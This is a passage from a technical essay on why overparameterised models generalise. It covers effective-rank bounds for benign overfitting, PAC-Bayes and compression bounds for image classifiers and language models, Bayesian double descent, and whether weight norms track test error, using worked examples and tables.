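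Bartlett and colleagues then split the directions into strong and weak ones at index k∗, the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn. Here n is the number of examples and b is a constant above 1, so the weak directions have an effective rank greater than the number of examples.

### The bound on excess risk

The theorem assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent components without heavy tails. Let s² be the noise variance and R the value of Rₖ at the split. If k∗ is below a fixed fraction of n, the variance of the minimum-norm interpolator is of order

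s² (k∗/n + n/R).

Bartlett and colleagues prove this in both directions, up to constants, so a small value is both necessary and sufficient for low variance. If k∗ is larger, or if no k qualifies, the excess risk is at least a constant times s².

The bound on the bias is of order ‖θ‖² λ₁ √(r₀/n) when r₀ is below n, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. For this bound to be small, r₀ must be small compared with n. This is hard to reconcile with the need for very many weak directions, because their total variance must stay small.

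Suppose that we have 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.0001. The weak directions have a total variance of 100. For k below 10, rₖ is between 101 and 110, far below n. At k = 10 it jumps to a million, so k∗ = 10 and R is also a million. The variance is then of order

s² (10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000) = 0.011 s²

before constants, and r₀/n is 0.11.

### Where the noise goes

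A short calculation shows how this model can fit every noisy label and do so little damage.

1. In the weak directions, each training input has a squared length of about 100. The inner product of two different inputs there is typically about 0.1, so the inputs are almost perpendicular.
2. Whatever weights w we put on the ten strong directions, they leave a residual at each training example, and the weak directions have to fit these residuals exactly. Because the inputs are almost perpendicular, the smallest weights that do this have a squared norm of about (sum of squared residuals)/100.
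3. The minimum-norm solution therefore minimises ‖w‖² + (sum of squared residuals)/100. This is ridge regression on the strong directions with a penalty of 100, although nobody added a penalty.
4. At its own training input, the correction for a residual has its full size. At a new input, the inner product is about 0.1 instead of 100, so each residual shifts the prediction by about a thousandth of its size, up or down at random. A thousand such shifts have a variance of 1,000 × 0.001² s² = 0.001 s², which is the n/R in the bound.

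The other part of the bound, k∗/n, is the ordinary error from estimating ten weights from 1,000 examples. The implicit penalty also multiplies those weights by about 1,000/1,100, and this shrinkage causes the bias.

A general formula that *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* takes from random matrix theory gives exact numbers. It uses the number κ for which the fractions λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) add up to n. On average, the fit recovers the fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the true weight in direction i. The variance is s²D/(n − D), where D is the sum of the squared fractions. Here κ is about 0.1, so the fit recovers 91% of the weight in each strong direction and 0.1% in each weak one.

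Suppose the signal strength is 4, all in the strong directions, and the noise variance is 1. The variance is then 0.009 and the bias 0.034, for an excess risk of 0.043. If the ten strong directions were known in advance, ordinary regression on them alone would have an excess risk of 0.010, while always predicting zero would have an excess risk of 4. Fitting the noise exactly with a million extra features adds about 0.03 to the excess risk of that regression.

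### The same size without a split

The table compares this model with two others that have the same numbers of examples and features and the same signal strength and noise variance. In the isotropic case all 1,000,010 directions have variance 1.

| Data | r₀/n | Variance | Bias | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strong directions, which carry the signal | 0.11 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.043 |
| Isotropic | 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.996 | 3.997 |
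| Ten strong directions, signal in the weak ones | 0.11 | 0.009 | 4.03 | 4.04 |

All three models have the same parameter count, the same VC dimension and a training error of zero. The effective number of parameters (n times the variance divided by s²) is about 9 for the good model and 1 for the isotropic one, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The effective ranks order this pair correctly because r₀ reflects the bias.

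In the isotropic example, rₖ and Rₖ are both p − k. With many parameters per example, k∗ is 0 and the variance bound is s²n/p, which matches the exact value, s²n/(p − n), when p is large. Low variance therefore requires p to be much larger than n, but the bias condition requires r₀ = p to be much smaller than n, so no p satisfies both. During the second descent in that example, the variance becomes small but the bias remains large.

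The theorem gives little information about the peak itself. With 1.1 parameters per example, no k qualifies if b exceeds 1.1, and the theorem then shows only that the excess risk is at least some constant times s², whereas the exact formula gives 10.4 times s².

The last row of the table shows that the excess risk depends on the true weights as well as the covariance. Bartlett and colleagues' bound includes the weights through ‖θ‖², which is 4 in the first row and 40,000 in the last. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) gives a more precise bound, in which the model loses all of the signal in the weak directions and, in the strong ones, an amount proportional to the square of (total tail variance)/n. For the first row, this bound gives 0.04 before constants, close to the true 0.034, whereas the original bound gives 1.3.

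### A property of the data and the solution rule

Complexity in this account belongs to the data distribution and to the rule that picks one exact fit among many. If we change the rule, the same data can have a different effective rank. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) studies the exact fit that minimises the sum of |weight|^q instead of the sum of squares. The effective rank of the tail then becomes, up to a constant that depends on q,

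(Σ λᵢ^(q′/2))² / Σ λᵢ^q′, where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1.

For q = 2 this formula gives R. For a tail with 100 directions of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.01, it gives 396 for q = 2 and 121 for q = 1.5, so the rule with q = 1.5 has effectively fewer directions in which to absorb noise.

Effective rank does not measure how hard a problem is for methods that don't fit the training data exactly. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyses a simplified problem with one strong direction, of variance γ, among d directions of variance 1. The labels depend only on the strong direction and have no noise. With γ = 100 and d = 50,000, the effective rank r₀ is 501, and the minimum-norm interpolator needs about that many examples. At 500 examples its error is still a quarter of the error from always predicting zero, because it recovers only half of the true weight. The best linear combination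 of the training inputs reaches the same error with about 15 examples, and one pass of stochastic gradient descent with a large step size does nearly as well. To reach that error, the best linear combination has to overshoot the training labels so far that its training error is worse than that of always predicting zero.

### Adding and subtracting a ridge penalty

If weak directions act as a ridge penalty, a real penalty should act as additional weak directions. Tsigler and Bartlett prove this. With a ridge penalty of λ, the sum of the tail eigenvalues in the bounds simply becomes λ plus that sum. The variance is of order

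s² (k/n + n Σ λᵢ² / (λ + Σ λᵢ)²),

with both sums over the tail. When the eigenvalues fall so fast that no tail has a large enough rank, a penalty can supply what is missing, and it can be tiny. For exponentially decaying eigenvalues, they give a case in which the penalty is about n·exp(−n^(1/3)), or 0.045 for 1,000 examples, and the error still vanishes as n grows.

In the opposite situation, the weak directions already penalise too much, and a negative penalty helps. In the worked example, the implicit penalty is 100, and a ridge penalty of −50 reduces the total to 50. This lowers the bias from 0.034 to 0.009 and raises the variance from 0.009 to 0.013, so the excess risk falls from 0.043 to 0.022. The model now overshoots the training labels, and its training error rises from zero to about the noise variance. Exact fitting can therefore be harmless without being the best choice. The later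 discussion of SRM covers how to choose the penalty.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Most results on benign overfitting let the number of dimensions grow faster than the number of examples. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) object that in practice the task stays fixed while the data grow, and they classify learning procedures by how the test error behaves in that setting. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the lowest possible value, and tempered if it levels off at a finite value above that. It is catastrophic if the test error grows without limit or, in classification, reaches the error of random guessing. One-nearest-neighbour regression, an old method, is tempered because its excess risk tends to the noise variance s².

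Kernel regression without a ridge penalty can produce all three types of overfitting. It is equivalent to minimum-norm linear regression on a fixed, usually infinite, list of features, so the eigenvalues play the same role as before. Mallinar and colleagues derive these limits from a closed-form approximation of the test error, which agrees with their simulations.

| Eigenvalues | Limit of the test error | Type | Example |
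|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i logᵃ i), with a > 1 | s² | Benign | No well-known kernel |
| 1/iᵃ, with a > 1 | a·s² | Tempered | Laplace kernel |
| Falling faster than any power of i | Infinite | Catastrophic | Gaussian kernel |

The Laplace and Gaussian kernels both measure the similarity of two inputs by their distance, but the Gaussian produces much smoother functions. For data in d dimensions, the Laplace kernel has a = (d + 1)/d, which gives an excess risk of s²/d. If the noise variance s² is 1, the excess risk is 1 in one dimension and 0.1 in ten.

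The effective ranks explain the boundary between the first two rows. For eigenvalues 1/iᵃ, rₖ is about k/(a − 1), so it reaches bn only when k is proportional to n, and the ratio k∗/n stays the same as n grows. For eigenvalues 1/(i log² i), rₖ is about k log k, so k∗/n shrinks roughly like 1/log n.

The bound k∗/n + n/R falls extremely slowly. With b = 1, it is about 0.18 at a million examples and 0.11 at a billion. Bartlett and colleagues prove that when the eigenvalues have the form 1/(iᵃ logᶜ i), overfitting is benign exactly when a = 1 and c > 1. They regard this as an unusual case, and consider a high but finite dimension the more typical setting for benign overfitting. When the eigenvalues decay exponentially and every direction also has a small extra variance, as measurement noise might add, overfitting is benign if and only if the dimension grows faster than n and the total extra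 variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The worked example is of this kind.

In a fixed dimension, smoothness alone is not enough to make an exact fit harmless either. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) measure the size of a function by a norm based on its derivatives. They prove, for a range of smoothness levels, that every exact fit whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible has an excess risk that stays above a positive constant. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label must also be wrong in a neighbourhood around that point. With n examples, each neighbourhood takes up a share of the space of order 1/n. A constant fraction of the examples have such neighbourhoods, so their combined share doesn't shrink as n grows.

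Mallinar and colleagues also trained image classifiers, which their theory does not cover, on data with flipped labels. Networks trained until they fitted every label were tempered, meaning that their test error settled above zero as the training set grew. Stopping training early made them close to benign. *Deep lifts* (2026) gives a related guarantee for deep networks that fit corrupted labels. Its bound on the risk also levels off, at the order of the network's width times the fraction of corrupted labels.

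Benign and tempered models memorise the same amount of noise, but they differ in how much of it affects their predictions at new inputs. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) measures the memorised noise in bits. If we flip 10% of 50,000 two-class labels at random, any classifier that fits them all has to store about 23,000 bits of noise.

### Knowing the spectrum well enough

The ranks come from the true covariance matrix, which we can only estimate, and small errors in the weak directions can change whether overfitting appears benign. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) gives an example with one direction of variance 1 and n² directions of variance 1/n². For 1,000 examples that is a million weak directions, and the variance of the interpolator is at most about 0.004 s². Raising the variance of 1,000 of the weak directions from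 0.000001 to 0.001 changes the covariance matrix by less than a thousandth of its largest eigenvalue. But the variance of the interpolator rises to about 0.17 s² and stays near that value as n grows, so overfitting goes from benign to tempered.

Imanov and colleagues prove that altering k directions, by any amount, changes the ratio D/n in the exact formula by at most 3k/n. Adding a few strong directions therefore has little effect on the variance, however strong they are. The eigenvalues close to κ matter most, and the influence of the others falls exponentially with their distance from κ on a logarithmic scale. So the spectrum needs less fine tuning than the eigenvalue formulas suggest, but we have to know it accurately near κ, a region usually neglected when estimating a covariance matrix.

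On real data the results are mixed. Imanov and colleagues fitted a model to 300 small images of digits, using 3,000 random ReLU features. The formula predicted a variance of about 1.1 s², and the simulated value was about 1.3 s². When they multiplied the variance of the 20 strongest directions by a large factor, the prediction did not change, but the simulated variance rose to about 3.4 s². They attribute the failure to dependence between the strong and weak directions in real images, which cannot be detected from the eigenvalues alone.

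Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, had more success with a different kind of prediction. For kernels that treat all directions alike, they approximated the kernel's eigenvalues by products of the eigenvalues of the raw image covariance, with polynomials of the image as the features. They used an estimated covariance matrix and a decomposition of the labels into these polynomials to predict how test error falls with more data on CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. This is good evidence that an estimated covariance can be enough in practice, at least for the overall learning curve, though the predictions also required information about the labels, as we would expect from the last row of the earlier table.

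All of these theorems take the features as fixed, or nearly so. Bartlett and colleagues note that the independence assumption of their theorem fails even for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models in a fixed set of features. Tsigler and Bartlett later removed that assumption for their upper bounds, which cover many kernel methods. A network that learns its features changes the covariance matrix as it trains, so its effective ranks depend partly on training. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) derives the same ranks in a second way, through uniform convergence over linear predictors with small weights.

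## The case for description length and prior preference

Effective ranks describe linear models with fixed features, whereas Andrew Gordon Wilson argues for a measure that applies to any model a computer can store and depends on the function that training selects. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson argues that a hypothesis class can be as large as we like if the learner favours the simpler functions among those that fit the data. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction that removes functions from the class. On this view, understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization".

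VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot represent a preference for some functions over others, because both measure the whole class rather than the function the learner picks. Wilson prefers two older kinds of bound, countable-hypothesis bounds from the 1980s and PAC-Bayes bounds from the 1990s. Both give each function or group of functions its own penalty, which depends on a prior, a set of weights over the functions that we fix before seeing the data.

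### A polynomial with graded penalties

Wilson's running example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each squared coefficient that grows with the power of x. Suppose that a quadratic w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² must pass through the point (1, 1), so its coefficients must add up to 1. With equal penalties, the solution with the smallest total penalty is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which predicts 37 at x = 10. With penalties of 1, 2 and 4, it is (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), which predicts about 18. The growing penalty reduces the weight on higher powers without removing them from the model.

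Wilson fitted a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that doubles at each degree. The same model fitted two smooth curves reasonably well and could also fit pure noise exactly. In another experiment, Wilson compared a quadratic, a plain polynomial of degree 15 and one of degree 15 with graded penalties on three problems, using 10 to 100 training examples. The graded polynomial did at least as well as the others at every sample size.

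Good predictions therefore don't require a small class, but the penalty has to suit the problem. The earlier polynomial of degree 1,000 was also chosen by a preference among exact fits, in that case for the smallest norm in ordinary powers of x, and its predictions were awful.

### A bound with its own penalty for each function

The countable-hypothesis bound needs a list of functions, possibly infinite, and a prior P(h) for each function h, with the priors summing to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the proof has three steps.

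1. For a single function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from its expected value. The probability that the test error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²).
2. Let η be the total failure probability we accept, and give each function a share P(h)η of it. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to P(h)η and solving for t gives the penalty for that function.
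3. The probability that at least one function breaks its limit is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most η.

So with probability at least 1 − η, every function on the list satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/η)] / (2n) ).

Since this bound holds for all the functions at once, it holds for whichever one training selects. The argument divides the failure probability among the functions, just as the earlier repair of the norm bound divided it among limits on the norm. The prior does not have to be correct for the bound to hold, but a prior that gives little weight to the selected function makes the bound loose.

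A sharper version exists for a function with no training errors. If its test error is r, it gets all n examples right with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The same division of η then gives

r ≤ 1 − exp(−[ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/η)] / n).

### From prior to file size

A code for functions supplies a prior if no codeword is the beginning of another, because the values of 2 to the power −(length in bits) then add up to at most 1. A function with a description of L bits can have the prior 2⁻ᴸ, and ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69L. The length of the shortest program that produces a function is its Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute this in general, but the size of any file containing the trained model is an upper limit on it, apart from a small term for marking where the file ends. The network's architecture and the script that loads it do not count, because we fix them in advance.

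The table applies both formulas to 50,000 examples with 95% confidence.

| What we store | Bits | Penalty, general version | Bound with no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solution that compresses well | 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| A list of random labels from ten classes | 166,000 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| A million raw 32-bit weights | 32,000,000 | 15 | 1.00 |

A raw copy of the weights gives a vacuous bound. The general penalty stays below 1 only if the file is at most about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, so a network with a million weights would have to be stored in an average of about 0.14 bits per weight.

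The second row shows why description length passes the randomisation test of Zhang and colleagues. If a network has memorised the labels, we can reconstruct them from the images and the network's file, so the file also describes the labels. Almost no random list of labels has a description much shorter than the list itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than lists. Memorising random labels therefore takes about 166,000 bits, and the sharper bound gives 90%, the actual test error.

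### From one function to a distribution

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single function by a distribution Q over functions, and limits the average test error of functions drawn from Q. The penalty contains KL(Q‖P), the average over Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)), which measures how far Q has moved from the prior. In one common form,

average test error ≤ average training error + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/η) + 2] / (2n − 1) ).

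If Q is the prior restricted to a set of functions with total prior probability m, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/m). If a network weight can take any value in a range that holds an eighth of its prior probability without hurting the fit, it adds 3 bits to the penalty instead of 32. When Q is a single function h, the penalty is again ln(1/P(h)), so the approach also applies to ordinary trained networks.

*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 500 training examples and two predictors, one that makes no training errors and one that is wrong on half of them. If the prior puts half its weight on each, a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees a test error of at most 6.2% with 95% confidence. A prior concentrated on a predictor with a training error of 10% gives a weaker guarantee of 15.5%, even though the average training error under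 the first prior is higher, at 25%. The guarantee depends on how much prior weight falls on good predictors.

Wilson attributes the second descent to flat solutions, where moderate changes in the weights raise the training loss only slightly. These solutions fill a larger share of weight space as a network grows past the interpolation threshold, and they are easier to find and take fewer bits to describe. Wilson measures this flatness with an effective dimension computed from the curvature of the training loss.

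### Image classifiers

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed the first non-vacuous error bound for a neural network with more weights than training examples. The bound was 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reports a bound of 96.5% on ImageNet, which it describes as "far from tight".

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) improved on these results by training networks to have short descriptions. They started from random weights and allowed only changes of the form Pw, where P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short vector. They then rounded the entries of w to a few levels and compressed the result. The table gives their bounds on the error rate at 95% confidence.

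| Data | Prior fixed without data | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

For the 58.2% bound on CIFAR-10, w had 3,500 entries with seven possible levels each, which takes at most about 10,000 bits. The penalty for a file of that size is about 26 points, as in the worked example, so the compressed network must have misclassified roughly a third of its training images.

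Most of these bounds are weak, but they depend on structure in the data. With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% for every length of w. On real images, a convolutional network was more compressible than a fully connected one with the same number of weights, and its bound was lower. The convolutional network lost this advantage when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, removing the randomness of SGD only raised the bound from 74.7% to 75.3%. This supports Wilson's view that the preference for simple solutions does not depend on that randomness.

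The 16.6% figure, which Wilson cites as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight, is an error estimate from held-out images. Lotfi and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the images, centred the prior on the result, and applied the bound to the other 20%. The best bound came from a w of length zero, meaning that no further learning took place. Lotfi and colleagues argue that bounds of this kind do not explain why the network predicts well. Of the two bounds, only the 58.2% one covers all of the learning.

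### Language models

Language models complicate the calculation because neighbouring tokens (the words or word fragments that the model predicts) are not independent, and the loss on a single token has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the examples and mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which caps the loss. For a compressed version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, their bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The bound on the error rate for the next token was 96.41%. Four larger models, of up to 849 million weights, had slightly lower bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits per token, but their error-rate bounds did not improve steadily.

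*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) obtained non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion weights by counting tokens instead of documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, then derived a tighter bound of this type. Their complexity term C is, up to a negligible addition, the number of weights per training token times the number of bits per weight times ln 2. If V is the number of possible tokens, the gap between the guaranteed loss and the training loss is at most

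C ln V + S√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding the weights,

where S measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In their illustration there are 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens. The four terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, a total of 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a training loss of about 2, the guaranteed loss is 3.8, and the bound would be vacuous at about 11. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing evenly among 7 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among 45.

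This is a strong guarantee, but C is essentially a parameter count. C is small because there are 20 training tokens per weight, so these models are far from the regime where the second descent occurs. On the open Pythia models, the bound improved with scale because S and the rounding loss shrank, while the two largest terms stayed the same.

Finzi and colleagues also estimated the information in a model without counting its weights. They added up how much the loss during training exceeded the final loss, and this sum bounds the number of bits the model can have learned from the data. The sum grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights. For the models they tested, it gave looser bounds than counting weights, but it would give tighter ones at 20 to 30 billion weights.

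### Compressed substitutes

The bounds often apply to a substitute for the model that people use. In the first study of language models, the compressed GPT-2 had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary one. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits per token, far above the loss from random guessing. Lotfi and colleagues report that the compressed model often produced ungrammatical text. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that earlier bounds needed compression or rounding, or covered only networks with random weights.

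Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newer bounds for language models avoid such severe compression. His reply holds for the work of Finzi and colleagues, where rounding raises the loss by only about 0.1 nats. But for image classifiers with many more weights than examples, the bounds that cover the whole learning process still certify networks much weaker than those in use.

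### Who chooses the prior?

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the training error is distributed under the prior. If the prior gives too little weight to good predictors, no choice of posterior Q can make up for it. We can therefore infer from a low bound that the prior suited the task, but not why.

Wilson's explanation is that real data and large neural networks both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. The ideal version of this idea is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts by averaging over all programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, objects that no prior is universal, and that every learner needs assumptions that hold in some circumstances and fail in others. The argument is that for any computable predictor of bits, we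 can compute a sequence that defeats it by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. This objection does not refute Wilson's position if the claim is only that short programs suit the problems people actually meet. That claim is empirical, and low bounds from a prior fixed in advance are evidence for it.

The length of a description also depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. Wilson estimates this difference to be on the order of kilobytes and calls it negligible for data sets of terabytes. It is not negligible for CIFAR-10, where a description must be shorter than about 18 kilobytes to give a non-vacuous bound, and the best compressed network took up little more than one kilobyte.

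### What happens near the peak

An upper bound on the error can be valid without rising and falling where the error does. Lotfi and colleagues reproduced double descent in their bound only "under select conditions", by fixing the length of w at 35,000 while widening a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. They expected the bound to get worse again at still larger widths. When they let the length of w vary, the total compressed size increased slowly with width, and the best bound came from a network with slightly more weights than training examples. Wilson's statement that these bounds describe double descent is therefore true of some experiments, but the theory does not predict double descent in general.

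Label noise is a more basic problem. In the earlier case of 50,000 two-class labels with 10% flipped, the 23,000 bits of stored noise make the general penalty at least 0.40 and the sharper bound at least 28%, while the best possible classifier is wrong on only 10% of noisy labels. More data do not help, because the noise grows in proportion to n, and neither does spreading Q over many exact fits, because they all contain the same noise. These bounds can separate learning from memorisation, but they cannot certify benign overfitting.

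### Bayesian double descent

In *Bayesian Double Descent*, Polson and Sokolov (2025) consider the best estimator for each model size under a prior on the weights, and they attribute the second descent to that prior. They also argue that this descent is compatible with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Bayesian methods apply this preference through the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model assigns to the data, averaged over its prior.

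One example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The model starts at one integer and keeps adding another, with both integers between −50 and 50 and all pairs equally likely. Only one of the 10,201 pairs produces the sequence, so the marginal likelihood is 1/10,201, equivalent to a description of 13.3 bits. Listing four integers from that range separately takes 26.6 bits.

The marginal likelihood can favour a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree if the prior gives smaller variances to the coefficients of higher-degree terms. The prior holds these extra coefficients close to zero, so they hardly change the predictions. Wilson is therefore right to disagree with Polson and Sokolov, who state that the marginal likelihood always favours models with fewer dimensions. Wilson attributes a well-known textbook result that favours fewer dimensions to a prior that gives every polynomial coefficient the same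 variance.

For their main illustration, Polson and Sokolov fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy points from sin(5x). Test error was lowest at about degree 5, peaked near degree 20 and fell again beyond degree 30. However, they used the minimum-norm solution, which is the Bayesian posterior mean only if we give all the coefficients the same prior variance and assume that the labels contain no noise.

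The isotropic example shows how much that assumption matters. The signal strength is 4, the noise variance is 1, and each of the p weights has a Gaussian prior with variance 4/p. The posterior average with the correct noise variance equals the ridge regression estimate with the best penalty. Its excess risk E solves E = 4/(1 + 4/(g(1 + E))), where g is the number of parameters per example. The third column below gives the KL term from prior to posterior in bits, computed for large samples.

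| Parameters per example | Excess risk, correct noise level | KL term, bits per example | Excess risk, minimum-norm solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 1.04 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 1.10 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 3.69 | 1.14 | 3.71 |

With the correct noise level, the excess risk and the KL term rise together, and there is no peak or second descent. The peak in the last column comes from treating noise as signal. Past the threshold, the prior still gives small weights higher probability, which limits the resulting error as the model grows.

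The KL term in the table is computed for the posterior with the correct noise level, so it does not measure the complexity of the minimum-norm solution. At every model size past the threshold, the weights that fit real-valued labels exactly form a set with prior probability zero, so any Q confined to that set has an infinite KL term. The KL term is finite only if Q includes functions that miss the labels slightly, and its value then depends on how large an error we allow.

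## Whether a small weight norm guarantees low test error

Two of the explanations so far depend on the norm of the weights. Belkin and colleagues argued that larger models predict better past the interpolation threshold because they can fit the data exactly with smaller weights, and Lee and Cherkassky used the squared norm in place of the VC dimension. For linear models we can calculate both the norm and the test error, so we can check whether the error rises and falls with the norm.

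### Error plotted against the norm

In the isotropic example, the excess risk is the squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. Below the threshold, the fitted weights are the true weights plus an error that comes only from the noise. This error has no preferred direction, so the squared norm of the fitted weights is on average r² + s²g/(1 − g). Above the threshold, the squared norm is r²/g + s²/(g − 1), as in the discussion of VC theory.

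The table uses signal strength 4 and noise variance 1, as before.

| Parameters per example (g) | Squared norm | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| 1.45 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 3.71 |

From g = 1.1 to g = 2, the squared norm and the excess risk fall together, as Belkin and colleagues argued. By g = 10, the squared norm has fallen to about a sixth of its value at g = 2, but the excess risk has risen from 3 to 3.71. The norm can shrink because the weights contain less noise, which lowers the risk, or because they contain less of the signal, which raises it. Past the threshold, the squared norm is r² − bias + variance, whereas the excess risk is bias + variance.

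Yichen Wang and colleagues derive the resulting curves in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*. If N is the squared norm, the excess risk of the isotropic model is N − r² below the threshold and

√( (N − r² + s²)² + 4r²s² ) − s²

above it. In our example these are N − 4 and √((N − 3)² + 16) − 1, which reproduce the table. The second formula has a single minimum, at N = 3, so there is no double descent along the norm axis. But two models share each value of N above 4, one on each side of the threshold, and the large one always has the higher risk. At a squared norm of 5, the small model has an excess risk of 1 and the large one about 3.5.

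Ridge regression gives a third relation between norm and error. With the best penalty, the excess risk is r² − N, so a larger norm goes with a lower error. This is because the best penalty makes the fitted weights and the remaining error perpendicular on average, so their squared lengths add up to r². With half as many parameters as examples, the best ridge fit has a squared norm of 3.3 and an excess risk of 0.70. A minimum-norm interpolator with the same norm has an excess risk of 3.0.

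### Random features reverse the order

Wang and colleagues conclude that models past the threshold do better than smaller models with the same norm. This holds for their random-feature models, but their own formula for isotropic regression contradicts it as a general claim. The results differ because in the regression they fix the number of features and change the amount of data. With 500 features, fits to 1,000 examples and to about 346 examples both have squared norm 5, and the fit to more data unsurprisingly predicts better. With random features, they fix the data and change the size of the model, and a small model cannot express the whole target.

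We can see the effect by altering the isotropic example. Take 100 examples with 200 features, but give the model p random mixtures of those features, each of them a sum with random Gaussian weights, divided by √p. A model with fewer than 100 mixtures misses a fraction 1 − p/200 of the signal and has to treat the missing part as additional noise. Its excess risk is

[4(1 − p/200) × 100 + p] / (100 − p).

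With p > 100 mixtures, the excess risk and the squared norm both equal 3p/(p − 100). A squared norm of 5 now occurs at both 69 and 250 mixtures, where the excess risks are about 10.7 and 5. The larger model does better, although both do worse than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 4. As p grows, the squared norm and the risk both fall towards 3, their value for the minimum-norm fit on the original 200 features.

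Wang and colleagues prove that this linear relation holds for random features in general. Past the threshold, the excess risk is a constant plus the squared norm times a slope that depends only on the number of examples and the eigenvalues of the features. So among random-feature models fitted to the same data, a smaller norm means a lower error. They don't claim that the norm is the best measure of capacity.

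However, the slope changes with the amount of data. If the eigenvalues fall like 1/i^1.5, the slope shrinks roughly like 1/n^1.5, so with ten times as many examples, the same increase in squared norm adds about 1/32 as much test error. A norm therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the number of examples.

### Norms that grow with the training set

Fitting more noisy examples usually takes larger weights. In the example with ten strong directions and a million weak ones, the weights on the weak directions needed a squared norm of about the sum of squared residuals divided by 100, and that sum grows in proportion to n. A bound that divides the norm by √n may therefore not improve as data are added.

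Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured this on MNIST. They trained networks with five layers of up to 1,024 units, one example at a time, until the output for the correct digit exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99% of the training images. This common stopping point makes runs with different amounts of data comparable. They then evaluated two published bounds for deep networks. Both multiply the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms (the most each matrix can stretch a vector) by a measure of how far the weights moved from their starting values, then divide by √n.

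As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell roughly like 1/n^0.43. The distance from the starting weights grew at least like n^0.4, the product of spectral norms grew like n, and the bounds grew like n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error falls to less than a third of its value while the bounds rise more than sixfold. A parameter-count bound matches the trend in the error better, because it shrinks like 1/√n.

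The experiment used no label noise, so noise cannot be the only reason for growing norms. Measuring distance from a better reference point did not help either, because networks that started from the same weights but trained on two different samples also ended up further apart as n grew. The result depends on the training method. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, and Nagarajan and Kolter do not rule out that norm bounds could work for networks trained with weight decay.

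### A classifier that fails on the flipped sample

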